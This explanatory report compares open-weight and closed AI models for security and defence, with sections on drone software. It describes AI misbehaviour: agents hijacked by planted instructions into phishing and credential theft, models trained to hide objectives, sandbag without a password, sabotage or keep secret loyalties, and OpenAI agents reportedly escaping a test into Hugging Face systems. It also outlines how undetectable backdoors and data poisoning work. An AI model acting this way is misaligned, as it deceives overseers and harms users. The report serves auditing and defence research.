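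These models were small, had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. It is unclear whether the result would hold for a model like gpt-oss, which is much more capable and might infer some of the missing material from the science that remains. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, called the protections for open-weight models immature overall.

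### A laboratory trial with novices

All these tests measure a model's knowledge, so they don't show what a person with no laboratory experience could do with the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

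The participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close (P = 0.059). People with AI also got further through the steps of the tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight reduction in success, no effect and a substantial increase. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight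 than the main result.

The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced of its value, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately, so the trial didn't test whether anyone could carry out a whole project.

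The trial tested only closed models, but the developers' safety filters were off, which makes the results more relevant to open-weight models. One of the models was OpenAI's o3, and the modified gpt-oss was close to o3 in biology. If o3 and its contemporaries gave novices only modest help, gpt-oss probably would too. In hindsight, this supports OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The trial is much less informative about the open-weight models people can download now, because the newest model it included came out in August 2025. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall abilities at about the level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since models, software and people's skill in using them keep improving.

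### Safeguards in 2026

Safeguards matter more when a model can give more help. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2, without retraining it, on tasks involving cyberattacks and on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reported that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test. The two models were only a few months apart in ability, so they differed much more in refusals than in skill.

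The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute similarly says that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open-weight models.

Closed models vary a lot in how well they resist misuse. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested four of them for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. The tests covered help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and FAR.AI estimated what each jailbreak would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, with no universal jailbreak found for less than about $14,000. FAR.AI did get past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and according to The Next Web it found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in them. The estimated cost of jailbreaking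 the weakest model was less than a hundredth of the cost for the strongest.

So keeping the weights private allows a developer to build strong safeguards but doesn't guarantee that it will. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the closed model with the weakest safeguards as easily as an open-weight one. A cost of $14,000 would deter a curious teenager but not a well-funded group.

Still, closed models seem harder to break on the whole. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's work, Davies said that its testers had broken every system they tried, but that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break. He attributed the improvement in some closed models to their developers' engineering effort, because more capable models were not reliably more secure.

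### Why a downloaded model cannot be patched

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so if someone finds a universal jailbreak, the developer may notice the attack in its records. It may also hear about the jailbreak from a tester. It can then block the prompt or replace the model, and the new defences apply to every user's next request. xAI and Google could both act on FAR.AI's discoveries in this way.

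An attacker can keep an old copy of an open-weight model and practise attacking it undetected for as long as they like. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek V4-Pro notes that once someone shares a working jailbreak for a released model, people with little skill can use it indefinitely.

A closed developer can't patch an attack it doesn't know about, but once it finds out, it can stop the harm from continuing. The clearest example of what happens when developers can't do this doesn't involve weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

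A model can also become more dangerous after its release if people build better software around it, connect it to new databases or find better ways of training it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the techniques available in 2025, but an attacker in 2030 can use whatever exists then. The developer of a closed model can restrict it if it turns out to be more capable than expected, but an open-weight developer can't undo a release and so needs a larger margin for error.

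Supporters of openness can reply that gpt-oss adds little for an attacker who can download a better model. This is true, but if the better model is also open-weight, nobody can recall that one either. The reply works well for gpt-oss, which seems to have been some way below the dangerous level when OpenAI released it, but it would be a poor defence of a model whose developer could not tell whether it had reached that level.

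## Searching downloaded models for hidden faults

OpenAI tested what other people might do with gpt-oss. People who plan to rely on a downloaded model worry instead that it may fail at a critical moment, or that its developer or someone else has planted a fault in it. Supporters of open weights reply that users can look for such faults themselves. DeepSeek's models are a good test of this claim because many organisations outside China use them, and some don't trust a Chinese developer.

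### Tests of DeepSeek's models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests measured how easily attackers could hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In agent hijacking, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing the user's task. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. With a common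 jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The hijacking result is probably the most important for a military user, because an enemy may have written the intercepted messages or foreign news that a decision-support system summarises.

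The evaluation also served a political purpose. It responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as evidence that "American AI dominates". That isn't a reason to dismiss the results, but they don't show that open models are less secure than closed ones, because one of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight.

While CAISI measured familiar weaknesses, CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether R1 wrote worse code for some customers than for others. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes giving the model 50 programming tasks and changing only a few words about who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike used 121 versions of this wording and sent every combination five times, which made 30,250 prompts for each model tested. Another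 language model then scored how secure the code was. A human scored 85 of the same answers as a check, and the scoring model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no extra words, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also did significantly worse when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it.

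CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative increase; the rise is about 8 percentage points. R1 answered each version of the prompt 250 times, so it gave 68 flawed answers in the Tibet version, where the baseline rate would predict about 48. A difference that large would be unusual in one comparison, but a few would probably occur by chance in 120. Several of the bad results involve subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, which is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone, and chance also can't explain the refusals.

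### Sabotage, weak training or bias

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to know why this happens. The most alarming possibility is that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage people the Chinese government dislikes. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, linked the findings to foreign influence and cyber espionage.

CrowdStrike thinks R1 probably wasn't deliberately trained to write bad code, and its own example supports this. When R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet, it left secret values in the code and handled users' data insecurely, but it also wrote invalid code that wouldn't run. A competent saboteur would want the software to run so that the victim would use it. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, which covers an earlier release of the results, adds that R1 wrote its most secure code for the United States,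 which a Chinese saboteur would be unlikely to want.

TechSpot also mentions a more innocent explanation, that R1 learned from worse code in some regions. Programmers in Tibet might have less experience, for example. This could explain the results for places, but it doesn't work well for groups. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that Islamic State projects had the highest rate of flawed code in the September figures, at 42.1%. The normal rate in that release was about 23%. R1 is unlikely to have seen much code by Islamic State programmers.

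CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is an accidental bias. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to avoid certain subjects. R1 could then have learned to associate names like Falun Gong with bad things, and started behaving badly in general when they appear. This would be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. This explanation fits best because it accounts for the refusals, the poor code and the results for the Islamic State, but nobody has confirmed it.

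The customer gets worse code whichever explanation is right, but the reason matters because a developer that planted one fault on purpose may have planted others.

Having the weights let CrowdStrike run R1 without the filters that DeepSeek may use on its app and online service, and also let it read the model's reasoning. In some of the refused requests, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the code and then replied that it couldn't help. No outside filter was running, so the refusal must have come from the weights. A customer of a closed service would have had trouble telling whether the model or a filter was responsible. But CrowdStrike found the problem through black-box testing, by sending prompts to a private copy and reading the answers, without looking inside the model.

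### Later tests of Chinese models

Open-weight models don't all seem to share DeepSeek's problem with hijacking. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of them than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models.

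The same evaluation shows that the wording of a test can make a model's safeguards look much stronger or weaker. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on flawed software without saying that the purpose was malicious.

Outside tests also help check developers' claims. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI's evaluation, which included private tests, put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models.

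CAISI downloaded these models and ran them on its own servers. It first reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up correctly. It warned that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's online services might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. So CAISI's results are most useful to someone who will also run the downloaded weights, such as a defence ministry.

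### Looking inside a model

A tester who has the weights (white-box access) can also search inside the model, by recording the very large number of intermediate values it calculates between the question and the answer. The tester can train a probe, a small program that learns to recognise something such as a lie from these values. They can also change the values to see how the answer changes, or start from a suspicious answer and calculate which inputs would produce it.

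How much internal access helps depends on the fault. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how much of a model's internal activity an auditor could see, how many questions they could ask and how large a probe they could use. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer that reported a model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had asked about. For detecting lies by four large language models, the crucial step was gaining access to a single layer of internal activity. Further layers didn't always help with types of lies that the probe hadn't been trained on. For measuring whether a model treated two groups of people differently, more questions and computing power mattered more than internal access.

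In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that people often cite as evidence for white-box access. The researchers trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it.

| Team | Access to the weights | Access to the training data | Found the objective |
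|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth team | No, only the model's answers | No | No |

The experiment shows that extensive access can reveal something that a team with only the model's answers misses. It can't show that access to the weights made the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, success relied heavily on samples of that data. This is a problem for the argument that open weights make models easy to check, because someone who downloads DeepSeek's R1 gets the weights without the data, and no team in the experiment worked under those conditions.

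In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it. They gave 56 models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and had ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which was a black-box one. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many different openings, and the investigated model continued them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format.

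The white-box tools did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. One tool meant to make models more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small AI model as the investigator, so human experts might get more out of the same tools.

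These results still somewhat favour openness. Users of a chat website usually can't remove the conversation format or write the start of the model's answer, but anyone who runs the weights can do both. A downloaded copy can therefore improve black-box testing, even when the tester learns little from the weights.

Testers with a copy of a model can also train it further and see what changes. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly in tests unless they received a password. A second team, which could examine the models' internal activity, had to identify them. It classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest models. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

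Training was more useful as a repair. A single correct example was enough to make the underperforming models do their best. Training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement didn't prove a model had been hiding anything, though this may not matter to a user who mainly wants a working model. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to repair than ones that hide their abilities for other reasons.

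### What 30,000 clean trials can show

Suppose an army downloads a model that recognises vehicles in drone photographs, and tests it on 30,000 photographs without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n photographs is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 30,000 photographs, 3/n is 1 in 10,000, so the army can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less often than that.

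This only works if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the army will use the model. Thirty thousand frames from ten videos would be much weaker evidence than thirty thousand independent trials, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes the model label a tank as a bus whenever the tank carries a particular pattern, a grid of 16 squares, each in one of eight colours. There are about 281 trillion such patterns. Ordinary photographs won't contain the right one. Even if the testers added a random pattern to every photograph, their chance of finding the right one in 30,000 attempts would be about 1 in 9 billion.

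| How often the fault appears in the test photographs | Chance that all 30,000 trials are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |
| Only with the secret pattern | Almost exactly 100% |

The army's calculation is still correct for photographs like those in the test, on which the model fails less than once in 10,000 times. But an enemy who knows the pattern can paint it on every tank and make the model fail every time. The calculation only covers failures that happen by chance, not ones an enemy causes by choosing the input. This seriously limits any approval that relies on random testing, including the legal review of a new weapon.

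More trials wouldn't help much here, but a good guess about what to test might. CrowdStrike sent about as many prompts as there are photographs in this example, and it succeeded because it guessed which words to try. It acknowledges that political bias in a Chinese model was fairly easy to anticipate. The auditors had no such guess at first in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), where researchers trained models to secretly serve one particular person or group. Standard black-box tests never detected the loyalty until the auditors learned whom the models served.

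### Backdoors that inspection can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some kinds of model, it can be impossible to find the pattern by looking inside the model, even for an army that has the weights. The paper gives two methods of planting a backdoor, which hide it from different people.

One method hides the backdoor from a tester who sees only the model's answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. The check treats a small part of each input, such as the last digits of some numbers, as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. To find even one input where the altered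 model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Someone who studied the weights might notice the signature check, though they couldn't produce an input that triggers it. The other method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. It works for a simple kind of network that makes a yes-or-no decision by adding up many cosine functions of the input. The developer is supposed to choose part of each function at random, but a dishonest one can choose numbers that look random and share a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which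 reverses the decision.

To tell these numbers from truly random ones, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Even an inspector who confirmed that the developer had used the right data and training procedure would miss the backdoor unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted developer must assume it might contain a backdoor. The warning is fair, but their white-box proof covers only small networks with a single hidden layer, and they call it a proof of concept. It is an open question whether this kind of backdoor would survive the extensive training that language models go through after their random start. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem means that no inspection method can be guaranteed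 to find every backdoor in every kind of model. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's models contain a backdoor or that searching is pointless.

### Poisoned training data

The developer may also be a victim, because much of the text that language models learn from comes from the internet, and an attacker can publish documents designed to plant a backdoor in any model that trains on them. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the text, which would be very difficult for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that roughly the same number of documents was enough across the model and dataset sizes they tested. Their models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The largest dataset was more than 40 times the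 size of the smallest, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was roughly 40 times smaller.

This is a danger for closed models too, and keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent it. But the developer of a closed model can search its training data for the poisoned documents, which the user of an open-weight model usually can't do.

The findings in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) are more encouraging for defenders. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor with 500 training examples, some with the trigger and some without. Through ordinary training, the model has to learn from these examples which inputs should set off the backdoor. A defender who has 500 similar examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too complicated for the defender to learn this way, it is also too complicated for the attacker to plant. Kaneko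 tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked well and resisted reconstruction.

Kaneko's result doesn't contradict that of Goldwasser and colleagues, because his attacker can only supply examples, while theirs controls the random numbers or the weights directly. A hostile developer can do either, so Kaneko's result is more reassuring about strangers who put poisoned data online than about a developer the user doesn't trust.

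The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which the weights don't provide. In practice, these examples come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating a failure. Our army would have to see the pattern on some enemy tanks before it could learn to recognise it. After that, having its own copy of the model would be an advantage, because the army could study the fault and retrain the model without waiting for a supplier.

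### Auditing a closed model

A fair comparison with closed models depends on what the developer lets an auditor see. The last column of the table below describes a government auditor with full access, including to the training data.

| | Downloaded open-weight model | Closed model through its public service | Closed model with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal activity | Yes | No | Yes |
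| Training data and records | Usually not | No | Yes |
| Can train the model as a test | Yes | Only if the developer offers this | Yes |
| Who chooses the tests | The tester | The tester, within the usage policy | The auditor, if the agreement allows it |
| Who can repeat them | Anyone with enough computing power | Any customer, until the model changes | Only people with the same access |

Full access to a closed model is better than a download for finding a planted fault. The auditor would have what the three successful teams had in Anthropic's experiment, and could also check how the developer trained the model. The main advantage of a download is that many people can examine the model, including people the developer would never have invited. This matters because a government auditor may be short of time or ideas, or may not want to embarrass an important supplier.

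Audits of closed models have so far given outsiders much less than full access. CAISI tested the abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the filters around them switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. But it reached them through online services, while it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the two companies tested each other's public models with some external safeguards disabled. As rivals, they have good reason to look hard for each other's faults, but both also have an interest in the public trusting closed models.

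Developers can do more to find faults in their own models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. A person working with an automated auditor picked out three models that Anthropic staff had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. However, the three saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, unlike the models in AuditBench, which were much harder to catch.

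A company can tightly restrict outside investigators even after a serious failure. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues report that in the 2026 investigation, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An outsider with a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 has more freedom to investigate it.

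A defence ministry could demand better terms before buying a closed model. It would need the weights, the training data, enough time to audit the model and the right to choose its own tests, and it would have to run the audited version on its own network. A closed model bought on those terms from a trusted developer would be easier to check than an open-weight model from a developer the ministry doesn't trust. The claim that openness makes defence systems safer is therefore strongest for models that come with their training data, and few of the leading open models do.

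Only a large customer can expect a developer to accept such terms. The United States might get them from OpenAI or Anthropic, but a small country probably couldn't, and downloaded models may be the only ones it can examine.

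## Open-source software in attack drones

A small country that can't get a full audit from OpenAI or Anthropic can still download software and build it into its own weapons. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian engineers have put openly published flight software into attack drones, and some have reportedly retrained published image-recognition models to help drones hit vehicles. Flight software and image-recognition models do very different jobs, and the most famous drone attack of the war is good evidence about only one of them.

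### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four air bases deep inside Russia. It smuggled small drones into the country and launched them from hidden compartments in cargo trucks, according to *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) says the attack took 18 months to plan and that the most distant target area, Irkutsk, was almost 2,500 miles from Ukraine.

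404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones flew on ArduPilot, a nearly 20-year-old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, commented under footage of the attack: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy."

ArduPilot reads a drone's sensors, keeps it stable and follows a planned route. Programmers wrote its rules as ordinary code, so it has no weights, and it can't recognise a bomber. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says ArduPilot let the drones in the operation continue along their paths autonomously. The article also mentions reports that Ukraine used AI to prepare the drones to hit weak spots on the target aircraft, with old Russian planes in museums as training data.

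It is unclear how much that AI contributed. President Zelensky said that Ukraine had used 117 drones, each with its own operator, which suggests that people did most of the aiming. Ukraine hasn't said which image model it used, or whether that model was based on a published one. The attack therefore shows that open flight code can work in a serious military operation, but provides almost no evidence about open-weight models.

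The damage is also uncertain. Scroll.media's *Spider's Web* repeats the SBU's claim of 41 aircraft worth over $7 billion, but calls them struck in one place and destroyed in another. US officials later estimated that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Even the lower figure is remarkable for such cheap weapons, though the smuggling probably mattered more than the choice of autopilot.

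### From camera image to steering

Image recognition matters most when jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which often happens near the end of the flight. Onboard software can then use the camera to keep the drone heading for the target.

A detection model takes a picture from the drone's camera and returns a list of rectangles marking the objects it has detected, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. The designers choose how high the score must be before the software acts on it. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but causes the software to miss more real targets.

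The tracking software links the rectangles from one picture to the next. It predicts where the object should appear and looks for a match, which helps when smoke briefly hides a vehicle, but it can switch to a similar vehicle nearby by mistake. Steering software then compares the target's position with the drone's direction of flight and calculates a correction, which the flight software turns into changes in motor speed.

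Small error rates add up quickly in this process. At 30 pictures a second, a detector that raises a false alarm in one picture out of 10,000 will raise one about every five and a half minutes. Tracking can discard an error that lasts for a single picture, but it won't help if the detector mistakes a particular bus for a tank in every picture, because the error then looks like a steady target.

In many drones that their makers describe as using AI, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the software only has to follow it. Some trackers do this by matching a patch of the picture from frame to frame, without a model trained to recognize objects such as tanks. A drone that searches an area and chooses its own target needs much more reliable recognition, since no person has checked that the object is a legitimate target.

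### What is known about open image models

There is little public evidence of which models specific drones use on either side. Ukrainian developers and outside analysts have described retraining published detection models on battlefield footage. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detection models, is a common starting point for this work. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone called the V2U carried a commercial computer with an Nvidia chip for finding targets. The chip could run an image model, but it is not evidence of whose model the drone used.

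Developers often train the published versions of YOLO on a public collection of pictures with 80 everyday categories, including people, trucks and aeroplanes but not tanks. An army therefore has to fine-tune the model on its own pictures, and it will normally keep the resulting weights secret. So a weapon can contain a model that began as open-weight but is effectively closed when the army uses it.

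The word "open" covers programs that people can inspect to very different degrees.

| Open component | What its developers publish | Usual job | What inspection can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight code, such as ArduPilot | Instructions written by programmers | Stabilising the drone and following a route | Why a sensor reading leads to a command, though finding every fault is hard |
| Image model, such as YOLO | Weights, and often the code to run and train them | Marking objects in a picture | How often it fails on chosen pictures; much less about why |
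| Language model, such as DeepSeek's R1 | Weights, usually without the training data | Summarising reports or drafting plans, usually away from the drone | How it answers chosen questions, including what it refuses |

Neither ArduPilot's long record of safe flights nor tests of language models are evidence that a detector works well. A drone's detector may also have only a few million weights, far below the 10-billion minimum in NTIA's report.

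### Open, proprietary and mixed systems

Armies can also buy the whole system from one company. Helsing, a German defence company, makes an attack drone called the HX-2 and develops the drone's AI itself. In February 2025 it announced that it would produce 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine. Helsing says the HX-2 can search for and re-identify targets without a continuous data connection and that a human operator stays involved in critical decisions, but outsiders can't test these claims.

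Auterion's founder, Lorenz Meier, created PX4, another open-source autopilot, and the company sells proprietary software and small computers that work with it. In July 2025 Auterion announced a Pentagon contract worth nearly $50 million to send 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine, or about $1,500 per kit, excluding the drone.

| | Built by the user from open parts | Proprietary, such as Helsing's HX-2 | Mixed, such as Auterion's kits |
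|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of adaptation | Fast for a unit with good engineers | Depends on the supplier, which can combine lessons from many units | The user can adapt the drone; the supplier adapts the guidance software |
| Testing | Many people test the flight code; each workshop tests its own changes | The supplier can test the complete drone | Many people test the flight code; the supplier tests the rest |
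| Updates | The user decides, so versions multiply | The supplier can issue one version to everyone | Split between the public project and the supplier |
| Cost | No licence fee, but engineers and failed flights cost money | The price includes development and support | A moderate price for the kit, plus the drone |
| Dependence on a supplier | Low for software, though not for chips and motors | High | The open flight code would remain available if the supplier left |

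These entries mostly follow from who holds the code. An independent comparison of how often the three kinds of drone hit the right target would be much more useful, but there doesn't seem to be one. Open parts probably have the biggest advantage when the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks and a unit can't wait for a supplier to respond. A proprietary system looks better for an army that has few programmers or needs thousands of drones to behave the same way.

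The US government wants the independence that open software provides, but it doesn't insist on open software. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies" and to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army that keeps its own copy of ArduPilot already has that control over its autopilot. A company like Helsing could offer the same control by handing over a working copy of its software and giving up any means of changing it remotely.

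Senator Ruben Gallego raised concerns about this policy in a letter to the defence secretary (Gallego, 2026). He cited the instruction to adapt commercial or open-source AI and the push for faster deployment, and questioned whether the Pentagon had properly analysed the risks to its own forces. He also asked how the Pentagon would stop an enemy from manipulating hastily fielded systems into attacking friendly troops or civilians.

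### Public scrutiny of code

Hobbyists, companies and researchers have used ArduPilot to fly many kinds of aircraft, and anyone who finds a fault can propose a correction. This is a safety advantage for military users, because a fault that tips their drones over in strong wind will also tip over a farmer's drone, and the farmer has no reason to keep it secret.

Scrutiny is less likely to catch a fault that someone has hidden on purpose. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source program that many computers use to compress data. A contributor had planted it after spending about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Freund noticed because remote logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. He could investigate because the code was public, but a slightly more careful attacker might have succeeded.

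An army can reduce this danger by examining each new version before installing it. It also has to test ArduPilot in conditions that hobbyists rarely encounter, such as flying through military jamming or with a warhead connected.

The argument that public scrutiny improves open software mostly fails for image models. Thousands of people can run a published detector and report that it misses trucks at night, but the error doesn't come from a faulty line of code that they could correct. They also rarely have pictures of camouflaged armour to test it on. Once the army has retrained the model, its version differs from the one the public can test.

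### What an enemy can learn from a published model

An enemy can also read ArduPilot's code and learn how the drone should respond when it loses its satellite signal or radio link. This may help the enemy design a jammer, though the army flying the drone can change those responses.

Anyone with a published image model's weights can calculate how changing each part of a picture would affect the model's detection score, and use this to design a pattern that makes a vehicle hard to recognise. Patterns that fool one model often fool related ones, so an enemy might use the public version to design a pattern that fools an army's secret, retrained one. The pattern would work less reliably on the secret model, especially if the army had changed it a lot or used several models together.

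Keeping a drone's model secret helps only for a while. A company that hosts a language model can keep the weights in its own data centre, but a drone that flies without a radio link has to carry its model on board. Some drones will land in enemy territory without exploding, and unless the manufacturer has protected the memory well, the enemy can copy the weights and study them in the same way.

Enemies can also interfere without knowing which model a drone uses. Russia placed car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited this as a way to confuse image-recognition software. This tactic requires only a guess that the software recognises aircraft by their shape. Keeping the weights private is still worthwhile, but it doesn't replace testing the drone against deception.

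### Changes in the field

Open software appeals to militaries mainly because units can adapt their drones near the front, but this also makes the software difficult to account for. Suppose a workshop finds that its drones miss tanks under trees, so an engineer lowers the confidence threshold. The drones now find more tanks, but they may also mistake more farm vehicles for tanks, and nobody tests this because the unit needs the drones that evening. If one later hits a tractor, investigators may examine the official version of the software, which doesn't include the engineer's change, and find nothing wrong.

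Keeping good records would solve much of this problem. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026. The guidance directs development teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. It also favours reusing existing software, including open-source software, over developing new programs. However, the record-keeping rules cover AI that helps write or test software, rather than every retrained model on a drone.

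Proprietary systems have an advantage here because the supplier can prevent unauthorised changes and knows which version it sent. But an army can get most of this benefit from open software by letting a drone arm itself only if it runs an approved version. Workshop engineers then have to wait for approval of their changes, which removes some of the speed that made open software attractive.

### Spread to armed groups

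The strongest safety objection to open drone software is that rebels and terrorists can download it as easily as Ukraine can. OpenUK compares cheap drone technology with 3D-printed guns, which may become impossible for governments to track fully. The comparison is imperfect because a printed gun is nearly a complete weapon, while a group that downloads ArduPilot still needs aircraft, explosives and people who can use them. Spider's Web also depended on a state intelligence service that could run a secret operation in Russia for months.

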